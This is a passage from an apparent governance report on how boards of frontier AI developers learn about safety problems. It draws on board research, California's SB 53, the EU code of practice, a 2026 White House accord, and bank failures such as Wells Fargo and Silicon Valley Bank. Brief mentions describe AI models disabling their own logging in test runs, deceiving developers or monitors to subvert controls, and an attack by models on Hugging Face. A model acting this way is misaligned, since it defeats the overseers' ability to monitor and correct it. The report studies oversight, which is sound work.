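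The study suggests that outside directors do well when they can learn the facts easily, so AI developers could make this easier, for example by giving directors technical staff of their own. That would make more sense than having fewer outside directors, which someone could also conclude from the study, because insiders have the strongest reasons to play down a hazard.

### French companies that choose their boards

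France has let companies choose between one-tier and two-tier boards since 1966, which makes it a good place to test Adams and Ferreira's theory. *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards* (Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues, 2014) finds that companies tend to choose one tier when insiders know much more than outsiders, and two tiers when insiders could easily enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. An earlier version of the study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, also finds that companies already under close watch from investors and financial markets are less likely to have two tiers.

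This is roughly what the theory predicts. A board that relies heavily on the chief executive for information loses the most if he stops sharing it, so a company in that position picks a board that monitors him less. Where the main danger is that insiders will enrich themselves at the company's expense, shareholders gain more from tough monitoring.

Belot and colleagues also find that chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs over poor performance at companies with two-tier boards, which they take as a sign of closer monitoring. A supervisory board that can't give orders therefore seems to have some power, at least when the problem appears in the accounts. But a chief executive can often hide a bad test result from the board, which is harder to do with poor annual results.

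The companies chose their own boards, so the difference in dismissals may come from differences between the companies rather than from the number of tiers. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest reading many studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what the directors then do. Gelter and Siems, who have assembled data on 147,000 companies in 14 European countries, write in *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* (2026) that there is also little research on the choice of tiers itself.

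### Boards in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to boards and know exactly what each person knows. In *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003) set up boards on which insiders had private information and reasons to misuse it. They gave some boards a majority of trustworthy but uninformed "watchdogs".

In a working paper from 2000, boards with watchdogs adopted the policy that was best for the institution in "the vast majority" of cases. In theory, the board needs to penalise insiders who give conflicting recommendations, but the watchdogs did about as well without penalties. This suggests that a voting majority of honest directors who aren't experts can get good decisions out of better-informed colleagues.

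Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2008), in *Board Structures Around the World*, then compared one-tier and two-tier boards. Even insider-controlled boards often put the institution's interests ahead of their own. Two-tier boards did so more often, but they were too cautious and often rejected good projects. One-tier boards with a majority of outsiders did best.

These experiments support giving outsiders the power to decide rather than only the power to refuse. A body that can only refuse can respond to uncertainty only by saying no. Rejecting good projects simply hurts an ordinary company, but some excess caution may be justified when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that could be dangerous. Even so, a safety committee that rejected too many safe models would soon lose the support of the people who appointed it.

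The laboratory boards had an easier task than real ones in one important respect, because their members knew that there was a decision to make and that the insiders had information about it. Real directors often don't know that there is anything to ask. A majority of watchdogs can't vote on a test result that never reaches the meeting, and being trustworthy doesn't enable them to detect a false bank document like those at Wirecard.

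### Profits and rare disasters

The studies done outside the laboratory mostly measure a board's performance by profits, share prices or the dismissal of chief executives. These measures are poor guides to how well a board handles the risk of a rare catastrophe. A company that ignores a hazard with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. Until a disaster happens, it will probably look better than a cautious rival, because it will have spent less on testing and released its products sooner.

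If a board halts a release, the company loses revenue whether or not the danger was real. If it was real, the halt prevents a disaster, but the accounts don't record that benefit. Harm to outsiders would reduce the company's profits only if they could sue or a regulator could fine the company. Good safety oversight could therefore look like bad management in the studies.

These studies are more useful as evidence about how directors use information. Duchin and colleagues' finding that uninformed outside directors make a company less profitable probably applies to safety as well, since directors who know too little to judge an investment are unlikely to be better at judging a test of a model's ability to deceive. The sizes of the effects don't apply to safety, and neither does the conclusion that a friendly board can be best. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders accept weaker monitoring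 in return for better advice and higher profits, but people outside the company who would be harmed by a disaster gain nothing from that trade.

A developer could collect better evidence from its own files. For each serious hazard, it could record when staff first noticed it and when the board heard about it. If the delay grew after the board gained a new power, managers might well be hiding more from the board.

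## What must already be reported to the board of a frontier AI developer?

Managers at a frontier AI developer mostly decide what to tell the board about safety. California, however, requires certain warnings from staff to reach directors at least once a quarter. The broadest promise to inform directors is the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, but it is voluntary. Signing the European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with a binding law.

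| Source of the duty | Legal force | Who is covered | What directors receive | How often | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: staff warnings | Binding | Developers above a computing threshold and with over $500 million in annual revenue | Staff disclosures and the company's responses | At least quarterly | Probably up to $10,000 per violation |
| California's SB 53: the developer's published safety framework | Binding once published | The same developers | Whatever the framework promises them | As the framework provides | Up to $1 million per violation |
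| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the AI Act | Companies that sign its safety chapter | Assurance about how the company manages risk | No fixed interval | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Reports from control teams and from internal and external auditors | No fixed interval | None of its own |

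### Staff warnings under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have a duty to inform directors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known developers above the computing threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. xAI probably counts as large now too, because SpaceX owns it and the law includes a parent company's revenue.

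A large developer must run an internal process through which certain employees can raise concerns anonymously. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though it doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

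This exclusion removes the duty to inform the accused person, but it doesn't forbid the company from informing him. If an employee accuses every officer and director, the company doesn't have to inform any of them. If she reports that a model is dangerous but accuses nobody, the chief executive will receive her warning along with the outside directors, and quite possibly before them.

The Institute for Law & AI seems too optimistic in thinking that the quarterly updates ensure a board has an accurate overview of employees' concerns. The law requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define one, and the institute itself notes that the company's lawyers could run it, as could an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. The law also doesn't specify who prepares the material for directors. Three months is nearly as long as the usual gap between major models, so directors could first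 read about a danger in one model when the next is almost ready.

Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, have a right to use the process. That could mean anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and the institute expects that a court may have to decide. Contractors don't qualify, although developers often hire them to test models. A narrow definition would also weaken anonymity, since a company can more easily guess who wrote a complaint if only 20 people could have written it. The law doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to identify the author.

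The hypothetical engineer whose model turned off its own logging in six test runs is probably a covered employee, because she tests models, but her finding may not qualify as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The six runs may be a sign that the model is starting to evade control, but the engineer could reasonably doubt that it poses a risk on that scale.

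An employee can use the internal process if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger she reports exists. The institute points out that she could therefore use the process honestly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished her.

An employee might prefer to call a director, but it isn't clear that the law protects her if she does. It protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A board has authority over the staff, but an outside director acting alone arguably doesn't. The argument is weaker still for a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since the trust can't instruct anyone at the company.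 California's general whistleblower law has a similar list of recipients and protects all employees, but only when they report a violation of the law.

The quarterly disclosures might also not reach some of the people responsible for safety. They go to the developer's directors, and at OpenAI the developer is presumably OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are only observers on that company's board, so SB 53 doesn't entitle them to the disclosures, although it does entitle Sam Altman, who is a director. Kolter should receive them anyway under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, but Christiano's right to board papers is less certain. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors either, so they would depend on the company or the directors they elected to pass the disclosures on.

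An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award her attorney's fees. Once she shows that her complaint contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the complaint. But the institute puts the state's fine for breaching California's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

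SB 53 gives directors no special remedy if the company doesn't share the disclosures. A director of a Delaware company could still use her right to inspect its records, and she would know which record to ask for. Reading the disclosures would make it harder for her to ignore a serious warning, because Delaware directors can be liable if they consciously fail to monitor the company. Executives and lawyers might therefore be tempted to phrase the company's responses as reassuringly as possible.

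### What SB 53 sends to the state

California's SB 53 requires developers to give much more safety information to the state than to their boards. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. None of these rules requires the developer to tell its directors, so state officials could learn about an incident before the board does. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state.

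Well-run companies would presumably tell their directors before telling a regulator. A deadline for reporting to the state can also make staff escalate a problem faster, because somebody has to decide whether it is reportable. But that helps only with incidents the law covers, and SB 53 defines them narrowly. Three of its four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

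The attack on Hugging Face may not meet this definition. Even if it did, the 15 days would start only when OpenAI discovered the incident, and by then the company was about to tell the public anyway. Its board needed to hear about the warning signs staff had seen in May and June.

SB 53 can make a developer's promise to inform its directors binding. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, their "internal governance practices" and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal deployment. If a developer promised in its framework to give a safety committee every test result above a certain severity, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to do so. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and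 made in good faith.

However, the developer writes the framework, so it can promise the board very little. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Companies may prefer vague promises because they are harder to break. SaferAI gave most frameworks low governance scores in 2025, which suggests that companies had left themselves a lot of discretion.

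### Where would an auditor's report go?

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside audits of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations under SB 813, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website.

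These laws mostly prepare for audits that later laws may require. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that another state law requires an independent auditor to carry out. That version regulated auditors but did not itself require developers to hire one. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, also expects more rules, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

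The 2025 version of AB 1405 required the auditor to give its report to the "auditee", meaning the company. That wouldn't guarantee that directors saw the report. The executive who commissioned the audit could receive it, correct some of the problems and give the board a short summary. Directors can avoid this by requiring in the auditor's contract that the full report be sent to them and to management at the same time.

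The same question arises for the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed in their companies. An evaluator who works alongside the staff could notice things that an occasional visitor would miss, such as a test that engineers keep repeating until it passes. But if she reports only to management, the board will depend on managers to pass on what she finds. She would be much more useful to directors if her contract let her report directly to the safety committee and stopped management from ending her work without the committee's consent.

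Evaluators also depend on the company for resources. According to the article on McNerney's website, METR used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. METR may well have been entirely fair to OpenAI, but a board would have more reason to trust an investigation it had paid for from its own budget.

### The EU's code of practice

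The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose to society. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the oversight of managers in more detail than SB 53 does.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing how they manage risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Oversight belongs to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. The code fits both one-tier and two-tier boards. A company can normally meet this requirement by assigning oversight to a specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee. The executive who monitors risk shouldn't also run the business activities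 that create it.

The supervisory body must receive assurance about whether the company manages risk adequately. Internal auditors can provide this, with outside help where appropriate. The company's leaders must also ensure that everyone with one of the four responsibilities has suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information.

Under the code, an overseer should therefore have access to information, and a committee that couldn't get test logs could reasonably complain that the company was breaking its commitment. But the code doesn't list the records the committee may see, specify how often it must receive reports, or give a single director a right to go to court. Its flexibility has some advantages, since OpenAI could rely on its existing safety committee even though that committee belongs to the parent company's board. Anthropic could perhaps argue that its trust is a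 suitable independent body, but the trust would need far better information to do the job.

*The Week in AI Governance*, a 2025 newsletter post, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that had signed or committed to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Microsoft was likely to sign, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines can be far larger than SB 53's penalties, but a company wouldn't automatically break the Act by failing to send its board a report.

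### What the White House accord promises directors

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too. The fourth layer is an independent board committee. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

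The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It must also ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. On paper, this would greatly improve what most boards receive. Directors could compare three accounts of the same controls, at least one of them from outside the company. If the people running a monitoring system thought it worked and an auditor disagreed, the committee would find out.

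The accord doesn't define an independent committee. American companies usually call a director independent if she has no significant business or family ties to the company, but she may still owe her seat to the person she oversees. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, and each has enough votes to choose the directors who would sit on his company's committee. OpenAI's existing safety committee is part of the Foundation's board, so the company would have to decide whether that committee counts or whether OpenAI Group needs its own.

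It's also unclear what the reports must contain. The accord names risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways. It doesn't set a threshold or deadline for reporting a problem, or grant a right to the records behind a report. The committee must make sure the company fixes "identified" problems, so staff could keep a worrying result from directors by classifying it as a bug. The Business Standard points out that the accord also has no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they do, one company's committee could receive much more detailed test results than another's.

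The committee's power to stop a model is the least certain part, because the four layers don't mention halting training or a release. Directors who must ensure that a problem is fixed could argue that they need the power to hold the model back until it is. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), even describes the committee's task as enforcing remediation. But management could reply that the committee's job is to monitor the repairs, and that executives decide whether the model can stay in use. A board could settle the matter by expressly giving its committee the power to halt work, which Delaware law allows.

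### The first deadlines

Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set deadlines. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), each company is to have its own safety-monitoring team and a contract with an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also agreed to announce by then how they would implement their internal controls, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

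On this schedule, directors may not learn much from the committee's first meeting. An auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month to negotiate access, examine the controls and report its findings. The company might finish its minimum standards on the day of the meeting. Directors would then rely mainly on management's description of controls that nobody had yet tested. They could still use the meeting to agree on what the auditor will examine and whether it can contact them without going through management, which would be more valuable than an early assurance that everything is fine.

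The White House statement sets a date only for the first meeting. A committee that met in January and then once a year would satisfy the deadline but would be of little use to a company that changes its models every few weeks.

### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and has long used this power against companies that break public promises, such as those in their privacy policies. A company that publicly promised independent oversight by a board committee and never set up the committee might therefore have deceived its customers, even though no law required one. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wants to enforce existing laws strictly.

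The accord's wording would make such a case difficult. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, argues that government lawyers would strike both words from a real agreement because nobody could prove a company had broken an agreement worded that way. The criticism is reasonable, but the text quoted by The Western Journal also includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which the FTC could more easily present as a promise.

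The December deadlines are firmer for auditors than for directors. A company that hasn't hired an external auditor by 31 December will clearly have missed the agreed date, but a company whose board committee first meets in March can claim that it aimed for January.

The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. A person choosing a chatbot probably doesn't think about board committees, but a bank or hospital that gives an AI agent access to its systems might, particularly if the developer mentioned the committee when selling to it. For a first offence, the FTC normally obtains an order to stop the deception, and the company pays civil penalties only if it later violates that order. The threat of FTC action might do more to keep companies from exaggerating their oversight than to make them improve it.

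Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, doubts that the agency would act on its own judgement. She told ABC News (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026) that people should be very sceptical of reports of the investigation because the current chair has said that only the president decides what the agency does. Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-policing, so he might not want the FTC to make it enforceable.

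A company that wanted to bind itself could instead write the accord's board committee, and the reports that the committee must receive, into its published safety framework. California's SB 53 would then require the company to follow that framework. To enforce this, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that any customer had been misled.

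## How do banks and listed companies get bad news past the chief executive?

The White House accord calls for AI companies to have an independent board committee and internal and external auditors. Large banks and listed companies have had such arrangements for years, often because the law requires them. Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank had most of them, but their directors still learned important facts late.

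### A risk officer with two bosses

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, authority over the risk committees of large banks' boards. Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* gives the reason that when banks take excessive risks, the losses can harm the public. This reason applies equally to AI developers.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the parent company of a bank with at least $100 billion in assets must have a board committee that deals only with risk. The committee reports directly to the full board and receives a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), an independent director must chair the committee, and the chief risk officer must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms.

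The chief risk officer must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. She has to tell the committee about emerging risks and about weaknesses in how the bank manages risk. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires her pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, so it would be hard to justify a bonus that depended on how fast the bank grew. The chief executive can dispute her report in front of the committee, but he can't lawfully stop her from giving it to them.

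The rule still leaves her to decide which risks to report. It also doesn't require the committee's consent to dismiss her, so she may hesitate to contradict a chief executive who could fire her.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer reported to the risk committee, as the rule intends. But Fortune (2023) found that she had stepped down in April 2022 and that the bank didn't appoint a permanent successor until January 2023. Interest rates rose quickly in those months, reducing the value of the long-term bonds the bank had bought with much of its customers' money. The risk committee evidently knew something was wrong, since it more than doubled its meetings to 18 in 2022, according to Banking Dive. In March 2023, depositors withdrew about $42 billion in 44 hours and regulators closed the bank.

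The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the bank's board had not received adequate information from management and had not held management accountable. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, but management did not properly highlight the problem to directors until November 2022. When the bank's calculations showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions behind them. A chief risk officer should object to such a change, or at least report it to the committee. The San Francisco Standard (2023) adds that executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no incentive to manage risk well.

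The vacancy doesn't excuse the directors, who knew the post was empty. They could have insisted on a strong temporary replacement, or hired someone from outside to check the figures they were discussing at their meetings.

### Audit committees with their own money

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, gives the audit committees of listed companies powers and duties that managers can't take away. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside accounting firm. It must set up a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee considers appropriate.

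The budget may be the most valuable of these. A committee that distrusts the chief executive can use it to start an investigation without asking him for money. Most of the German supervisory boards in the Gleiss Lutz survey had no budget of their own.

Section 301 is much less useful for AI safety, because the complaints channel covers only accounting and auditing. An engineer whose model turns off its own logs doesn't have an accounting complaint, unless perhaps the company has misled investors about the problem. The power to hire advisers belongs to the audit committee, so a separate safety committee would need the board to give it the same power and budget.

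The section applies to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX. Stock exchanges exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from several board rules, but not from the requirement that all audit committee members be independent directors, so even Meta must comply. OpenAI is still private. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it intended to list on Nasdaq, and International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* relayed reports that trading could begin before the end of November. A newly listed company has a year to make its audit committee fully independent.

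### Lawyers who must report upward

Sarbanes-Oxley also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to write rules for companies' lawyers. Since 2003, these rules, known as Part 205, have required lawyers to report serious misconduct internally, over the chief executive's head if necessary.

The duty begins when a lawyer has credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely. She first tells the chief legal officer, or both him and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must investigate and, unless he reasonably concludes there was no violation, get the company to respond. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She can skip the executives if reporting to them would be futile.

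Under Part 205, material violations include breaches of duty to the company as well as breaches of securities law. Delaware's courts now hold that officers have a duty to report serious warning signs upward, so a lawyer who learned that an executive had deliberately hidden an alarming test result from the board might have to report the executive. Part 205 also covers companies that have filed to sell shares to the public but haven't yet done so, so it has applied to Anthropic's lawyers since October at the latest.

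The SEC's Part 205 covers only lawyers who practise before the SEC, for example by advising on what a company must tell investors. An employment lawyer who handles an engineer's complaint probably has no duty under it, and the engineer certainly doesn't. A junior lawyer can satisfy the rule by telling her supervisor, so a warning may go no further if the supervisor misjudges it. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so directors can't use it to sue a lawyer who failed to inform them.

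### Asking the head of risk control

Since 2014, section 25d of Germany's Banking Act has let the chairs of a supervisory board's risk and audit committees get information directly from a bank's heads of risk control and internal audit. If a bank has no such committee, the chair of the supervisory board has this right. Managers must be told about the inquiry but can't refuse it. Outside these cases, German lawyers still disagree about when a supervisory board may question employees.

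The risk committee also decides what information managers must give it about strategy and risk, in what format and how often. It could require a list of every changed assumption in the bank's risk calculations, which would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank. Germany's financial supervisor expects banks to tell the supervisory board before they replace the head of risk control, and to explain why.

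An American bank's chief risk officer must report bad news to directors without being asked. In Germany, the chair of a bank's risk committee has to ask the officer for it. The American duty is better when directors don't know what to ask, but the German right is better when the officer is afraid to raise a problem she knows about, because a direct question gives her a reason to answer. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany extended a similar right to audit committees outside banking. Any member of those committees can start an inquiry, while an ordinary member of a bank's risk committee must persuade the chair to ask.

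### The missing number at Wells Fargo

Managers at Wells Fargo pressed branch employees to meet sales goals, so employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank dismissed thousands of these employees over several years, and directors who knew the number would have seen how widespread the problem was. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by a committee of independent directors, traces what the board heard and when.

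| Date | What directors heard | What the bank's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2015 | 230 dismissals, from an investigation that began in Southern California | 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The same |
| 8 September 2016 | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 | The same |

In May 2015, the board's risk committee received a figure of 230, about 9% of the true number for the two previous years. The figure was accurate for one investigation, which had counted only employees with at least 50 suspicious changes to customers' phone numbers in three months. But the committee had asked about the whole division, and several directors left the meeting believing the problem was mostly local. They learned the total of 5,300 only when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

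The chief executive, John Stumpf, had told the people drafting the paper to include the number and percentage of employees dismissed. They wrote in a later draft that about 1% of employees in the branch network had lost their jobs over sales abuses in 2013 and 2014. During a conference call, someone removed the figure. None of the participants interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, called the figure unreliable and that the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, supported her. The head of internal investigations had defended it.

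So a division head, rather than the chief executive, blocked the information. A reporting line that starts just below the chief executive can't pass on information that a division has kept to itself.

Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could take problems to the board, but the independent directors' 2017 report on the bank's sales practices found that he had no "directive power" over the divisions. Claudia Russ Anderson, the community bank's risk officer, reported mainly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to Loughlin. When a regional manager talked to Loughlin about sales pressure, Tolstedt told the manager to stop talking to him.

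But Loughlin knew more than he passed on. In April 2014 he learned that the division had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales abuses the year before, but directors didn't receive figures on that scale until May 2016. In December 2014 he told the risk committee's chair that there was a "good story" on sales practices and that he didn't think the committee wanted to hear it. The chair replied that it did. Two months later, the bank's risk report to the board lowered its rating of the danger from high to medium. Loughlin seems to have believed that the division was improving, and a second reporting line doesn't help much when the person using it is too optimistic.

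Employees' allegations reached the audit committee through the complaints channel in most quarters, but in reports of 50 to 150 pages that grouped them with embezzlement and expenses fraud. From 2013 the committee's papers began with a list of highlights, which didn't include sales abuses before 2014. Some of the bank's employment lawyers recognised from about 2011 that sales pressure was causing the cheating, but their department saw the cheating mainly as employees gaming a bonus scheme. It concentrated on the potential cost of lawsuits by the dismissed employees.

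Outsiders did more than any of these devices to inform the board. The board began to receive regular reports after a Los Angeles Times article in December 2013, and began to press management hard after the city sued in May 2015.

The independent directors had an interest in concluding that managers had misled them. A California State Assembly document notes that the four investigators included the chair of the risk committee, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that their report failed to find the scandal's root causes. The directors do admit in the report that the board should have demanded more detail and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. They seriously doubted her by October 2015, but she ran the division until July 2016. The figures for dismissals are harder to dispute because they come from the bank's own records.

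### What would internal auditors test?

Wells Fargo's internal auditors rated the bank's systems for detecting sales abuses "Effective" in 2011 and again in 2013. Rising dismissals didn't alarm them because they took them as a sign that the bank was catching offenders. They judged the pay plans balanced after reading them, without interviewing branch staff about how the plans worked in practice. In July 2012 the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They didn't follow up, and one said he had assumed the sender was doing so.

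Auditors at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm and on-call staff responded, so an auditor who checked only those two steps would have been satisfied.

Schuett proposes a more demanding kind of internal audit for frontier AI developers. He starts from the Three Lines Model, which many listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second line is specialists who help them and challenge their decisions. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in the work of the other two and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee.

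The auditors Schuett proposes would examine how a developer decides which dangerous capabilities to test for, so that nobody could avoid a bad result by not running the test. They would attend meetings where staff discuss results and challenge interpretations that seemed too convenient. They could use early test results to predict later ones, to help show how much the tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere. If they had the technical skill, they could also check whether a model could deceive the people testing it.

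Auditors would also check the company's security, for example by hiring outsiders to attack its systems, and whether staff follow the company's safety framework. Some frameworks commit the developer to pause when its safeguards are too weak. A pause is extremely expensive, so Schuett expects the people involved to be tempted to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor could read the documents behind that conclusion and interview the people who reached it.

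Outside evaluators rarely do this work, because they mostly test models. An internal auditor can follow one decision for months and see what happened to a warning after the evaluators left. Schuett wants auditors and evaluators to share findings, use the same terms and, where possible, combine their reports. Otherwise, he warns, a board might believe its safety framework works, unaware that the company never put parts of it into practice. He also wants outsiders to audit the company's governance, since they are more independent than its own employees.

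Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow a developer down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that could have added weeks or months. He replies that delay can also be in a company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But Alphabet's investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, and investors may not punish a company for a danger that falls on other people.

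Management's informal influence over auditors is a harder problem, and Schuett relies on outside reviewers as a partial remedy. Few people understand both auditing and AI, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. But there is no established method for auditing a frontier AI developer, and a new one could quickly go out of date.

Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these problems. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries, but that may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. He says it's difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

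Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have to set up an internal audit unit if it went public. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq withdrew its proposal for a similar rule in 2013 after companies objected to the cost.

### What carries over to AI developers?

An AI developer could adopt any of these measures before a law requires it. Having a chief risk officer report to the safety committee, or letting the committee's chair question the head of testing, would take few resources. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that the risk staff inside each research team should then report to the chief risk officer rather than to the head of the team.

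Banks also have supervisors, who can reach directors without going through management. On 31 May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's bank regulator wrote directly to Silicon Valley Bank's board about the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco 2023). The directors therefore had an outside assessment of management nine months before the bank collapsed. At the largest banks, supervisors work on site all year. No government agency examines AI developers in this way, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will have no legal power over the companies.

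Supervisors can also punish a bank that ignores them. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management, and the restriction stayed in place until 2025. But supervisors don't always act in time. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, the Federal Reserve official who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse admitted that supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems as they got worse.

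Banks also have standard ways to measure many of their risks. A risk committee can ask how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point, set a limit and see when managers exceed it. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model that sometimes deceives its monitors. A chief risk officer at an AI developer would often have to report test results whose meaning experts dispute. Directors would struggle to tell whether managers had changed a test for good reason or to get a more convenient result, a difficulty that Silicon Valley Bank's managers exploited even with standard measures.

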